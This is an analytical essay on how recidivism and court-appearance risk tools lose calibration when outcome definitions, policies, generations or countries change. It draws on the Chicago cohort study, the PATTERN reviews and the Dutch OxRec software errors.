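To separate the two rates, a researcher needs a second source, such as a survey of offenders or victims, or police reports that include crimes with no arrest. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) used police reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016 to calculate how often an arrest followed.

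The arrest rate for violence varied greatly between places and types of offence, so two counties with the same amount of violence could have quite different rearrest rates. For assault and robbery, police generally arrested white offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in jurisdictions with a larger share of Black offenders. Arrests for violence vary in these ways even though many researchers regard them as the least biased measure of offending, partly because police have less discretion over them.

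Researchers still can't use these data to correct a risk tool. The data leave out crimes that nobody reported, so the true arrest rates are probably lower. They also don't identify offenders, so a researcher can't link an incident to someone's prior record and estimate how the chance of arrest varies with X.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) instead tries to measure the bias within the COMPAS data. It finds a gap of 12% to 19%, depending on the method, between the recidivism rates of otherwise similar Black and white defendants. The article describes this as a strong, though not conclusive, indication of racial bias in arrests. "Strong" seems too generous, since defendants who are similar on paper may differ in ways the file doesn't record, and differences in offending could explain some of the gap.

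### A different outcome under the same name

Two agencies can both predict "missed court" but define it differently. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) followed 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Its main outcome was a bench warrant, a judge's order to arrest someone who didn't come to court. In the control group, 12.1% of clients received a warrant at their first court date in the study, and 20.7% received at least one during the study. If the county used records of whether clients received any warrant during the study to predict whether they would receive one at their first court date, Δ would be about 1.9 for the group as a whole.

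A missed court appearance also doesn't always lead to a warrant, because judges can decline to issue one if the person has a good excuse, such as illness. People who miss court haven't necessarily fled. Bao and colleagues point out that models described as predicting "flight risk" generally count every missed appearance, including those of people who couldn't get time off work or find transport.

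The length of the follow-up period matters in a similar way. The two-year period in the COMPAS data includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial needs the risk only until the case ends, so if the case takes less than two years, the two-year figure will usually be too high.

### Changed policy

Courts have also tried to lower the risks that their tools predict. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson argue that this makes older records misleading. American legislators have been changing the pretrial system to jail fewer people, and many jurisdictions have made risk tools central to the reform. But developers trained those tools on defendants who went through the old system, without the new forms of support. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions" and expect them to overstate risk.

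In the Santa Clara study of one such reform, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly chose about half of the clients to receive text messages seven days, three days and one day before each court date. At the first date, 9.7% of this group had a warrant, compared with 12.1% of those who received no reminders. Random assignment gave the two groups almost the same mix of ages, charges and past warrants, so the difference is close to a pure concept shift.

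Records from before the reminders began would have a Δ of about 1.3 for clients who now receive reminders. Although this improvement is useful to the county, it is a small shift for an auditor to detect. With 100 profiles, Bias Scan would need roughly 10,000 records to reach its threshold.

A tool's builder couldn't subtract a standard amount for reminders either, because trials have measured different effects. In one of the five earlier trials that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, reminders cut missed arraignments by 8.2 percentage points from a base of 21%. Another, with 946 defendants, found slightly more warrants among those who received messages, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

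The trials mostly support Koepke and Robinson's prediction for missed court dates. For rearrest, bail reform could also push the error in the opposite direction. Before a reform, judges may have detained defendants who worried them for reasons not in the file, so the old outcomes cover only the people they were willing to release. If the reform also frees the people judges would have detained, the rearrest rate among released people with the same recorded predictors may rise.

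### The tool's own use

A risk tool can cause concept shift even if the people, their behaviour and the policing stay the same. Mishler and Dalmasso show this by giving each person two possible outcomes, one if the judge releases them and one if the judge detains them. The records show only the outcome of the decision that the judge made. Take people who are alike in everything that affects the decision and the outcome. If π is their chance of detention, μ₀ their reoffending rate if released and μ₁ their rate if detained, the recorded rate is

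(1 − π)μ₀ + πμ₁

The tool is meant to change π. Suppose half of a group would reoffend if released, and nobody can reoffend in jail. When judges detain 20% of the group, the recorded reoffending rate is 40%. If a new tool gives the group high scores and judges detain 60% instead, the recorded rate drops to 20%. The group is as dangerous as before, but P(Y|X) has halved. If the agency then retrained the tool on the new records, the tool would give these people a score of 20%, and judges might release them.

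The shift can also make a fair tool unfair, as Mishler and Dalmasso show with a simulation of lending. In one group of applicants 80% have high incomes, and in the other 60% do. The tool uses only income to predict who will become a homeowner. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and an 81% chance with one, and lenders approve 30% of them. The tool predicts that low-income applicants won't own a home, which is correct for 55% of them in each group. The tool is therefore fair by the standard of equal predictive values, which requires a prediction to be right equally often in each group.

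Lenders then use the tool to find low-income applicants in the poorer group and approve more of them. If they approve 80%, the prediction is correct for only 29% of these applicants, while it remains correct for 55% in the other group. The tool now fails the standard because lenders used it to help the poorer group, and the gap grows the more they help.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging a tool by what would happen without the intervention, such as whether a defendant would reoffend if released. A change in detention doesn't affect this outcome. But nobody observes this outcome for people in jail, and estimating it requires records of everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. Their proof also assumes that outcome rates under release and under detention stay fixed, so the recommendation doesn't protect a tool when court reminders or changes in policing alter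 those rates.

### A difference that nobody recorded

A covariate shift in a fact that the file leaves out looks like concept shift, as it did for the crude tool that ignored prior arrests. Housing could have the same effect. Suppose that people with priors reoffend at 60% if they are homeless and 30% if they have housing, in county D and county E alike. Two thirds of the people with priors are homeless in D and one third in E. If neither county records housing, their files show these rates for people with priors:

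- **County D:** 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 30% = 50%
- **County E:** 1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 30% = 40%

A tool trained in D gives everyone in E with priors a score of 50%, which is ten percentage points too high on average. If D's records had included housing, the tool would have learned the rates of 60% and 30%, and both would be correct in E.

The rates of 50% and 40% could also come from two counties with the same share of homeless people, if both homeless and housed people reoffended less in E. In that case, recording housing would not make a tool built from D's records accurate in E. An agency therefore can't know whether better records would help until it finds out what differs between the places.

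### Diagrams of what differs

Causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each factor to everything it directly affects, help work out which differences between settings matter. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim extended them in a 2011 paper on "transportability", or when a relationship found in one setting can be carried over to another. Their selection diagrams add a marker wherever the settings differ. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar method, adding one variable for the setting and an arrow from it to each factor it directly affects.

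For counties D and E, one arrow runs from the setting to housing and another from housing to reoffending. Once we know a person's housing, knowing their county doesn't help us predict their risk. More generally, P(Y|X) is the same in both settings if the predictors block every path from the setting to the outcome. Singh and colleagues call such predictors a separating set.

Adding predictors doesn't always help, because some of them introduce a new statistical link between the place or period and the outcome. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu at several sites. Flu raises body temperature, but the sites measure temperature differently. A recorded fever therefore means different things at different sites, and a model that uses it is less stable across sites than one that doesn't.

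Prior arrests had the same problem in the town with light and heavy policing, because they reflected both a resident's tendency to offend and how heavily the town was policed. A tool that ignored prior arrests would have predicted a 20% chance of offending for every resident. That was the correct average under both kinds of policing, but it would not have shown which residents were more likely to offend.

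Singh and colleagues also present a diagram for recidivism. It contains race, other demographic facts such as age and gender, prior convictions and the outcome, and the only arrow from the jurisdiction goes to race. This means that jurisdictions differ in their racial mix, and any other differences between them result from that. Under this assumption, the risk estimates of a tool that includes race among its predictors can still hold in another jurisdiction.

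That assumption is hard to accept when the outcome is rearrest. Fogliato and colleagues found large differences between places in how often a violent crime leads to arrest, so the causal diagram needs an arrow directly from the setting to the outcome. Singh and colleagues call this "label shift", using the term differently from the definition given earlier, and exclude it because no set of predictors can block a direct arrow. Changing the definition of the outcome also creates a direct arrow.

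Leaving an arrow out of a diagram is a strong claim about the world. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that, without outcomes from the target setting, nobody can test whether the predictors block every path.

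## What happens when older records are used to predict for a later generation?

Researchers can test whether the link between predictors and outcome has changed if they have outcomes for both generations, as they do in a long-running study of Chicago children. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023), Montana, Nagin and colleagues trained models on the older children in that study and compared the models' predictions for the younger children with what later happened to them. The models were well calibrated for the older generation but overpredicted arrest for the younger one by as much as 89%. The researchers call this systematic gap "cohort bias".

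The evidence about people already in the justice system is less direct. It comes from Wisconsin court records and yearly reviews of a tool used in federal prisons.

### The Chicago experiment

The Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of children. Montana and colleagues used data on 1,057 of them. The older cohort was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger cohort in the mid-1990s. The models had to predict whether police had arrested each person between the ages of 17 and 24, which the researchers determined from Illinois records covering 1995 to 2020.

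The researchers used two sets of predictors. The smaller one contained six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. The full set had 35 predictors, including aggression, household income and the neighbourhood's violent crime rate. Apart from fixed facts such as sex, the study measured the predictors at about the same ages in both cohorts.

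For the main results, the researchers fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the classic set. They fitted a lasso version, which shrinks weak weights towards zero, to the full set. Ridge regression and random forests gave similar results.

To check calibration, the researchers fitted a straight line through zero relating actual arrests to predicted probabilities. A slope of 1 means the predictions are right on average, and a lower slope means they are too high. The slopes for the classic and full models were 0.97 and 0.99 in the older cohort, but 0.53 and 0.64 in the younger one. For the younger cohort, the classic model therefore overpredicted arrests by 89% (1/0.53 = 1.89) and the full model by 56% (1/0.64 = 1.56). When the classic model predicted a 40% risk for this cohort, the actual rate was about 21%.

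At a predicted risk of 40%, the older cohort's records have a Δ of about 2.5 as a sample of the younger cohort.

The models' ranking of people worsened less. The AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the classic model and from 0.730 to 0.712 for the full one. In an interview, Sampson (2026), a coauthor of the study, points out that a tool can rank people correctly "and still exaggerate how risky anyone actually is".

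The actual level of risk also matters when a government decides whether a prevention programme is worth its cost. Montana and colleagues mention the Perry Preschool Program, whose participants were born around 1960, at the start of a long rise in crime. Analysts estimated its benefits, including less crime, at more than seven times its cost. If a programme halves the chance of arrest, it spares 16 people in every 100 from arrest when the risk is 32%, but only 8 when the risk is 16%. Perry's benefit-to-cost ratio may therefore be too high for children who grow up when crime is falling.

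### Did the models pick out the wrong people?

Montana and colleagues also trained models on the younger cohort and compared the two sets of rankings. On average, only 53% of the people one model ranked in the riskiest quarter were also in the other's, compared with 25% expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 44% to 64% across eight combinations of method and predictors.

When the researchers instead compared different methods within the older cohort, the overlap was 65% to 98%. They concluded that the poorer agreement between cohorts came from cohort bias, not the choice of method.

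This comparison probably overstates the effect of the generation gap. The models for the older cohort were all trained on the same people, whereas the comparison between cohorts used models trained on two different, fairly small groups. Even within a single generation, two models trained on separate small samples would make somewhat different predictions by chance. A better baseline would have measured that difference.

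The weights in the two classic models are more direct evidence that the ranking should have changed. The last column in this table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true weights were the same.

| | Older cohort | Younger cohort | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.770 | −1.696 | below 0.001 |
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 | 0.841 |
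| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.881 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 | 0.007 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 | 0.001 |
| Family poverty | 0.209 | −0.112 | 0.074 |

The intercept sets the overall level of risk. The similar sizes of the standard errors suggest that the researchers standardised the predictors. If they did, the intercept gives the risk of a person with average characteristics. That risk fell from about 32% to 16%, which is again a Δ of about 2.5.

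Some of the weights changed as well as the intercept, so an agency could not have corrected the predictions just by lowering everyone's log odds by the same amount, which would have kept the ranking. Having an immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort and a higher risk in the younger one. Having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor of arrest, while being male and having low self-control mattered about as much as before.

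The evidence about poverty is weaker. Montana and colleagues list its weight among those that changed, but with a p-value of 0.074, the difference could well be due to chance. They also note that which weights change depends on the set of predictors they use. The study is therefore better evidence that the weights as a whole were unstable than that any particular risk factor had gained or lost importance.

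### Race, prior arrests and drug arrests

Montana and colleagues tested whether cohort bias was a form of racial bias and whether it affected only people at low risk. This table gives the slopes for the younger cohort, with the overprediction in brackets.

| | Classic model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.53 (89%) | 0.64 (56%) |
| White and other participants | 0.45 (122%) | 0.56 (79%) |
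| Black participants | 0.60 (67%) | 0.70 (43%) |
| Latino participants | 0.49 (104%) | 0.62 (61%) |
| Everyone, with a recent arrest as a predictor | 0.60 (67%) | 0.74 (35%) |

The models overpredicted arrest in every racial group, so racial bias alone can't explain the result. The proportional error was smallest for Black participants, which seems to conflict with Sampson's claim in his Vital City essay that arrest rates fell most for the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youth. But a smaller proportional error can be larger in percentage points. With these slopes, a predicted risk of 50% for a Black participant corresponds to an actual risk of 30%, a gap of 20 points. A predicted risk of 20% for a white participant corresponds to an actual risk of 9%, a gap of 11 points.

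The model in the last row of the table is closer to the risk tools courts use, which often rely heavily on criminal history. The researchers added whether police had arrested the person at 17 or 18 as a predictor, then predicted arrests from 19 to 24. The overprediction was smaller but still substantial. They got similar results when they used arrests from 17 to 21 to predict those from 22 to 24, and when they used juvenile arrests from ages 10 to 16.

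The models also overpredicted arrest for the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, and for those more than two standard deviations above the mean for low self-control. The self-control result is weak evidence because, if the scores follow a bell curve, only about 2% of people would be that far above the mean, or fewer than ten members of the younger cohort.

Changes in policing are another possible cause. Police have a lot of discretion over drug arrests, so Montana and colleagues repeated the analysis without them and got almost the same results. But this doesn't rule out a change in enforcement, because they kept disorder arrests, over which police also have discretion. According to Sampson's essay, disorder arrests in Chicago fell by nearly 100% between 1995 and 2020, compared with 90% for drug arrests. Montana and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of the same data,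 which found that changes in behaviour and in enforcement contributed about equally to the difference in arrests between the cohorts.

### Different people or different times?

The younger cohort might have had fewer arrests because its members had easier childhoods, which would be a covariate shift. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) had already tested this explanation with the same 1,057 people.

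They used a statistical model to sort people by their pattern of arrests from age 10 to 33. About 79% belonged to a group with almost no arrests. Another 17% had a moderate number, peaking at 0.35 arrests a year at age 19. The remaining 4.5% had many, peaking at 1.44 a year at the same age.

In the older cohort, 74% of people belonged to the group with almost no arrests, compared with 88% in the younger one. The older cohort had about three times the odds of being in the moderate group instead of the lowest one. After Neil and colleagues adjusted for self-control, welfare receipt, sex, race and immigrant generation, this ratio rose to 4.2. It should have fallen if differences in childhood had caused the gap, so the gap was a concept shift.

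About two thirds of the difference between the cohorts' arrest rates from ages 17 to 24 arose because fewer people in the younger cohort belonged to the groups with more arrests. Nearly one third arose because arrest rates within the same group differed between cohorts, mostly in the groups with many arrests. A tool that correctly identified persistent offenders could still be wrong about how often police would arrest them.

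Unmeasured differences between the cohorts could still explain some of the gap. Montana and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to be the main cause, since the error was large and their predictors covered most of the established risk factors. Adding neighbourhood data from ages 9, 13 and 17 didn't reduce the error. They also argue that finding an unmeasured cause would not help the tools in use today, which have far fewer predictors.

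It is harder to know whether the year of birth itself matters. The older cohort passed through the ages of 17 to 24 between about 1996 and 2012, and the younger one between about 2011 and 2020. The gap could have come from growing up at a different time, or from being a young adult in a decade with less crime and fewer arrests. The answer affects which scores a court should distrust. If the decade caused the gap, an old tool would also give scores that are too high to a 40-year-old whose own generation supplied the training data.

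### How far the Chicago result applies

The size of the error is uncertain because the younger cohort was small. Judging from the group shares that Neil and colleagues report, it contained about 350 people, and probably well under 100 of them were arrested between ages 17 and 24. The slopes for individual racial groups are estimated from even fewer cases. Still, an error of 56% to 89% that recurs with different methods and predictors is hard to dismiss as noise.

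The direction of the error depends on the time and place. All the children came from one city, where the major types of arrest fell by at least two thirds from the 1990s until recently. Montana and colleagues note that many of these trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a model trained on the younger cohort could underpredict arrests in the next cohort.

Most importantly, the participants were a cross-section of Chicago's children, and most had few or no arrests, whereas courts and prisons use risk tools on people who have already had contact with the justice system. The smaller error in the models that included a recent arrest suggests that tools based on criminal history may age somewhat better, although those models also covered a shorter period. Montana and colleagues call for similar studies of people with arrest or conviction records.

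### Eighteen years of Wisconsin convictions

Li, Goel and Ash (2022), in *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied about 1.5 million criminal convictions in Wisconsin from 2000 to 2018. They used sex, age, type of offence and number of prior cases to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years of judgment. Their models were logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

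To imitate an agency that learns from past cases, the researchers trained each model on two consecutive years and tested it on two later ones. For example, a model trained on cases from 2010 and 2011 predicted outcomes for defendants from 2013 and 2014. They repeated this for 14 training periods.

The AUC was stable throughout, but the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants narrowed. In the earliest period, the rate was about eight percentage points higher for Black defendants. By the end, the gap was below two points.

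The defendants in the tests also changed from period to period, so this result doesn't show that old training data caused the larger gap. Li and colleagues then tested all the models on one fixed set of cases from the whole period. The models trained on older records again had much larger gaps between Black and white defendants, in both false positive and false negative rates. Since the test cases were the same for every model, the difference must have come from the training records.

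But some of that difference may come from how the state kept its records. The researchers counted prior cases using a database that starts in 1970 but is incomplete for the early years. The average number of recorded priors was about four times as high in 2018 as in 2000, and the researchers attribute the increase at least partly to missing records. Someone with two earlier cases might have none on file in 2000, while a similar person in 2018 would have both. A model trained on the early files would learn the wrong relationship between a low count and the outcome, even if defendants' behavior never changed.

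That is still concept shift, and it would harm a real tool just as much, but it is weaker evidence that society had changed. Li and colleagues also report no calibration results by period, so we can't confirm from their study that old records lead to overprediction among convicted people. Overprediction is plausible, though, because the recidivism rate fell over the period.

### A federal prison tool under yearly review

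The US First Step Act of 2018 requires regular checks of PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), which the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to place people in one of four risk categories. PATTERN adds points for factors such as a young age, a long criminal history or misconduct in prison, and subtracts points for completed programmes. It has separate scales for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. General recidivism means any return to federal custody or any new arrest except for minor traffic offences, normally within three years of release.

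The categories affect how long people stay in prison. People classed as minimum or low risk can earn five more days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes they complete.

PATTERN's ability to rank people has hardly changed from one review to the next. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives AUCs from 0.75 to 0.79. The 2022 edition (2023) gives 0.76 to 0.78 for people released in the 2018 fiscal year, and the 2023 edition (2024) gives 0.745 to 0.776 for 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year.

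Calibration is harder to check. PATTERN gives people points and a category instead of a stated probability, so the reviewers had no predicted rate to compare with the actual one. They could only check whether the same score or category corresponded to the same rate in different groups. The 2024 review's counts give these rates of general recidivism within three years for men:

| | Minimum risk | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
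|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 32% | 63% | 80% |
| Black | 7% | 30% | 55% | 76% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 31% | 58% | 76% |
| Native American | 12% | 56% | 78% | 87% |
| Asian | 3% | 20% | 53% | 80% |

By this measure, Native American men in the low-risk category reoffended about as often as Black men in the medium-risk category, but only the low-risk category qualifies for the extra credit.

People in the same category can have different scores, so the reviewers also compared people with equal scores. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have a new arrest or return to custody, and Black women were 7.9 points less likely than white women. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely than white men, and Native American women were 11.1 points more likely than white women. On the violent recidivism scale, however, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than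 white men with the same score to have a new arrest for a violent offense.

These gaps are not clear evidence of ageing. The 2024 review describes the error for Black men and women as continuing to worsen. For Black women, it grew from 6.9 points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 among those released a year later. But the later group included only 1,237 Black women, and chance could easily produce a one-point change. Over the same year, the error for Hispanic men shrank from about six points to just over four.

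The reviewers acknowledge that changing arrest rates may have influenced the results. They also note that the tool already overpredicted Black women's risk in the data used to develop it, so change over time can't be the whole explanation. Most of the gap between groups seems to have existed from the start.

In April 2022, the attorney general raised the cut-off between low and medium risk on the general scales. This made more people eligible for the extra credit and reduced most of the racial disparities in eligibility, but it did not change what a given score meant for each group.

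The reviews are a limited test of cohort bias because successive groups left prison only a year apart and had similar overall recidivism, whereas the Chicago cohorts were born 6 to 17 years apart. The pandemic may also have affected arrests among people released in 2019, whose three-year follow-up ran into 2022.

Later results will be harder to interpret. PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so people released that year are the first whose time in prison could have depended on their scores. The reviewers also warn that the pandemic and civil unrest of 2020 may have changed policing.

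### How long agencies wait to update

Many tools are never checked every year in this way. Montana and colleagues report that agencies commonly go ten years, or even more than 15, between updates. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency predicted whether defendants would miss court with a tool developed in 2003 and not updated until 2020. That 17-year gap is as long as the longest gap between birth years in the Chicago study. In his essay, Sampson suspects that agencies with fewer resources use even more outdated tools, though he gives no figures.

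The Chicago results can't show how wrong New York's scores had become, because New York's tool predicted missed court dates, not arrests. The link between a person's record and missing court may change faster or slower than the link between their record and arrest. For example, text-message reminders can change the link with missing court as soon as a court introduces them.

A tool's data are also older than the tool itself. A builder who wants three-year outcomes can't use records of anyone released within the last three years, and the analysis takes additional time. The PATTERN review published in August 2024 covers people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019.

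Frequent checks don't guarantee quick corrections. A review published in January 2021 found discrepancies in how PATTERN's developers had scored and coded its items. The Justice Department published a rebuilt version that December and formally adopted it in April 2022, 15 months after the review. Like the old version, the new one overpredicted the general recidivism of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people.

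Nobody has established how often a tool needs updating. Montana and colleagues recommend updating frequently, giving recent records more weight, and adding measures of social conditions, but they leave the right interval between updates to further research.

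## What happens when a risk tool built in one place is used in another?

A risk tool can badly misjudge the level of risk in a new place and still rank people there fairly well. Researchers found this when they tested the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) in the Netherlands, because it was built from the records of Swedish prisoners. They corrected the predicted level of risk before Dutch probation services began using the tool in 2018. The services suspended it in February 2026 because government inspectors had found that the probation software had never calculated the risks as intended. The software errors are a separate problem from the tool's Swedish origin, and the best-known figures about the failure measure only those errors and the effect of two missing predictors.

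### From Swedish prisons to Dutch probation

Researchers at the University of Oxford published OxRec in 2016, having trained it on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. It uses facts such as sex, age, past violence, employment, income and drug misuse to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years, with separate estimates for violent offences and for any offence.

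Each answer adds to a person's score or subtracts from it. The standard formula for turning such a score into a probability is

Risk = 1 − S^exp(score)

where S is the share of people with a score of zero who don't reoffend in the period. If S is 0.7, someone with a score of zero has a 30% risk. Drug misuse adds 0.571 to the score for any reoffending, which would raise that person's risk to 47%.

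At the request of the Dutch probation services, the developers tested the tool on Dutch records from 2011 and 2012. These covered 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 others whom the services had assessed, and the researchers followed each person for two years. The Dutch prisoners differed from the Swedish ones in several ways:

| | Swedish prisoners | Dutch prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 36 | 30 |
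| Earlier conviction for violence | 53% | 67% |
| Latest offence was violent | 38% | 54% |
| Drug use | 23% | 30% |
| Violent reoffending within two years | 21% | 16% |
| Any reoffending within two years | 59% | 44% |

The Dutch prisoners reoffended less, even though they were younger and more of them had a history of violence or drug use, which suggested a higher risk.

The Swedish formula therefore predicted far more reoffending than occurred. Its overprediction closely followed the ratio of Swedish to Dutch reoffending rates, which was about 1.3 for prisoners. This is good evidence of concept shift, because the formula would have predicted the lower Dutch rates if they had come from a different mix of people. Judging by the overall rates, the Swedish records as a sample of Dutch prisoners have a Δ of about 1.8 for any reoffending and about 1.4 for violent reoffending. The overprediction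 was worse for people who hadn't been in prison, because they reoffended even less.

Some of the shift may have come from differences in how the predictors were defined. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's report on the probation services, notes that 11 of the 13 predictors in the Dutch version have different definitions from the Swedish ones. In Sweden, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while in the Netherlands volunteering and looking after children count too. The report warns that such changes can distort the estimates, because the weights depend on the definitions. For example, a weight learned from people with paid jobs may not suit someone who volunteers.

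The tool also ranked people less accurately in the Netherlands. The AUC for violent reoffending was about 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 among Dutch prisoners, and it was between 0.65 and 0.68 for the other outcomes and for people who hadn't been in prison. As in county B, a different mix of people could explain the drop.

### Correcting the level

The researchers adjusted the formula separately for prisoners and for everyone else. They changed S, the baseline, and then multiplied all scores by a single number to correct their spread, but they did not estimate new weights for the individual predictors. After the adjustment, the ratio of predicted to actual reoffenders was 1.0 in every group they tested.

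The totals were almost bound to match, because the researchers had fitted the adjustment to the outcomes of the same people. A stronger test would have used people assessed in a later year.

The researchers also checked calibration at different levels of predicted risk and found it adequate. But this check can miss errors that cancel out among people with similar scores. If employment mattered less in the Netherlands than in Sweden, for example, and drug misuse mattered more, some people with a predicted risk of 40% would have a higher true risk and others a lower one. The Dutch adjustment assumed the same relative weights in both countries, although several weights had changed between the two generations in the Chicago study.

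The researchers also set new cut-offs. For violent reoffending, a predicted risk of 10% or more counts as medium and 30% or more as high. For any reoffending, the cut-offs are 30% and 50%. The false positive rate depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the Dutch prisoners who did not reoffend violently, 68% had a predicted risk above 10%, but only 6% had one above 30%.

### What the inspectors found

By 2023 and 2024, the probation services were using OxRec more than 43,500 times a year, which press reports rounded to 44,000. Staff had to complete it whenever they advised a prosecutor or court about a suspect or offender. When the Inspectorate examined the source code in 2025, it found three errors that had been there since 2018:

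- The software used the prisoners' formula for people who had not been in prison, and the other formula for prisoners. This made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
- It classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because the formulas were swapped, these people received the correct one by accident.
- It gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the formula for any reoffending, so the estimates for people who misused drugs were too low.

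The wrong weight was a minor error. In the earlier example with an S of 0.7, it would lower the risk from 47% to 45%, and without the later adjustment of the scores it could not change any risk by much more than two percentage points. The swap was a more serious error, especially for general reoffending, where the two formulas differ most.

The Dutch version also lacked two of the original predictors. The probation services left out migration background because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity. The software gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The Dutch records had no data on the other predictor, severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the software treats everyone as if they didn't have it.

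These omissions hardly affected the totals in the validation study, because adding the same amount to everyone's score makes no difference once the baseline has been adjusted to fit. But *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* points out that they do matter when a probation officer assesses one person. Someone with psychosis gets an estimate that is too low, and the officer can't record the condition in the tool.

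### A fifth or a quarter?

The Inspectorate's press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (2026), put the share of the tool's recommendations that had been wrong at about a quarter, but the report itself gives 21%. The "quarter" seems to be a loose rounding. A member of parliament repeated the higher figure in written questions to the government, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026), and the state secretary for justice replied with the lower one.

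Both figures are based on possible combinations of answers to OxRec's questions, not on actual recommendations. The Inspectorate listed every combination, more than 2.9 million in all, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once with the intended formula and once as the probation software did it. It then compared the results.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
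| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Combinations with a probability that was too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The share of combinations that ended up in the wrong category was 21% for reoffending of any kind and about 6% for violent reoffending.

These percentages would describe real cases only if every combination were equally common. Half of the combinations, for example, are for women, who made up only 6% of the Dutch prisoners in the validation study and 12% of the others.

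This also casts doubt on the claim that the tool mostly underestimated risk. The questionnaire has four options for time in prison, and three of them are six months or longer. The tool applied the formula for non-prisoners to people in those three groups, which made their estimates too low. Three quarters of the combinations fall in these groups, which probably explains why the Inspectorate found underestimates in 75% of combinations. But the probation services also assess many suspects and offenders who haven't been in prison, and the swap made their estimates too high. If they were the majority, the tool may have overestimated risk more often than it underestimated it.

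The simulation compares the software with the original OxRec, which includes both missing predictors. It therefore counts the omission of migration background as an error, although the services left it out to comply with the constitution. Even a perfect installation of the Dutch version would have failed this test for some combinations.

### The developer's reply

In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputed parts of the Inspectorate's account. Fazel said that the errors arose when the tool was built into the local software, and that the original developers had no part in this. The Inspectorate's examination of the code supports the first claim, at least for the swapped formulas and the wrong drug weight. But the developers had already left the missing predictors out of the Dutch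 validation.

Fazel also rejected the claim that OxRec relied on old Swedish data, since the developers had revised the model for the Dutch population. This is partly right, because the revision used Dutch records to set the overall level of risk but kept the relative weights of the predictors from Swedish prisoners. The Dutch records were also about 14 years old by the time of the suspension.

According to Fazel, the Inspectorate had also overstated the effect of the errors. In a simulation of 100,000 people, the developers found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Inspectorate's results. Based on the averages in the table, the typical error, in either direction, was about 0.9 percentage points for violent reoffending and about 5.2 points for any reoffending. The figure for any reoffending falls to about 2.1 points if overestimates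 and underestimates cancel out, and a more realistic mix of people could lower it further.

Letting errors cancel out in this way makes sense for predicting the total number of reoffenders, but it does little for an individual defendant. An overestimate for a suspect and an underestimate for a prisoner may cancel out, but both people still have the wrong score. Some of the errors in the Inspectorate's simulation exceeded 15 points.

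Fazel's reply is more persuasive on severe mental illness. No more than 3% of people in comparable samples have such a condition, so leaving it out has little effect on the average, though it could still have a large effect on the people who have one.

### How much of the failure was concept shift?

The problems with OxRec fall into three groups, and the Inspectorate's simulation measured only two of them.

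| Problem | Type | Counted in the 21%? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped formulas | Software error | Yes |
| Wrong weight for drug misuse | Software error | Yes |
| Two missing predictors | Choice made when adapting the tool | Yes |
| Weights from Swedish prisoners | Possible concept shift | No |
| Changed definitions of predictors | Possible concept shift | No |
| Dutch level of risk from 2011 and 2012 | Possible concept shift over time | No |

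Both sides of the Inspectorate's comparison used the Swedish weights and the same Dutch adjustment. Any error in these therefore cancels out, and none of the 21% is evidence of concept shift.

The swap, though, affected the scores in a way that resembled concept shift. It applied the link between answers and reoffending in one population to people from another, who reoffended at different rates even when they gave the same answers. A programmer could find and fix the swap by reading the code, but finding concept shift requires data on outcomes.

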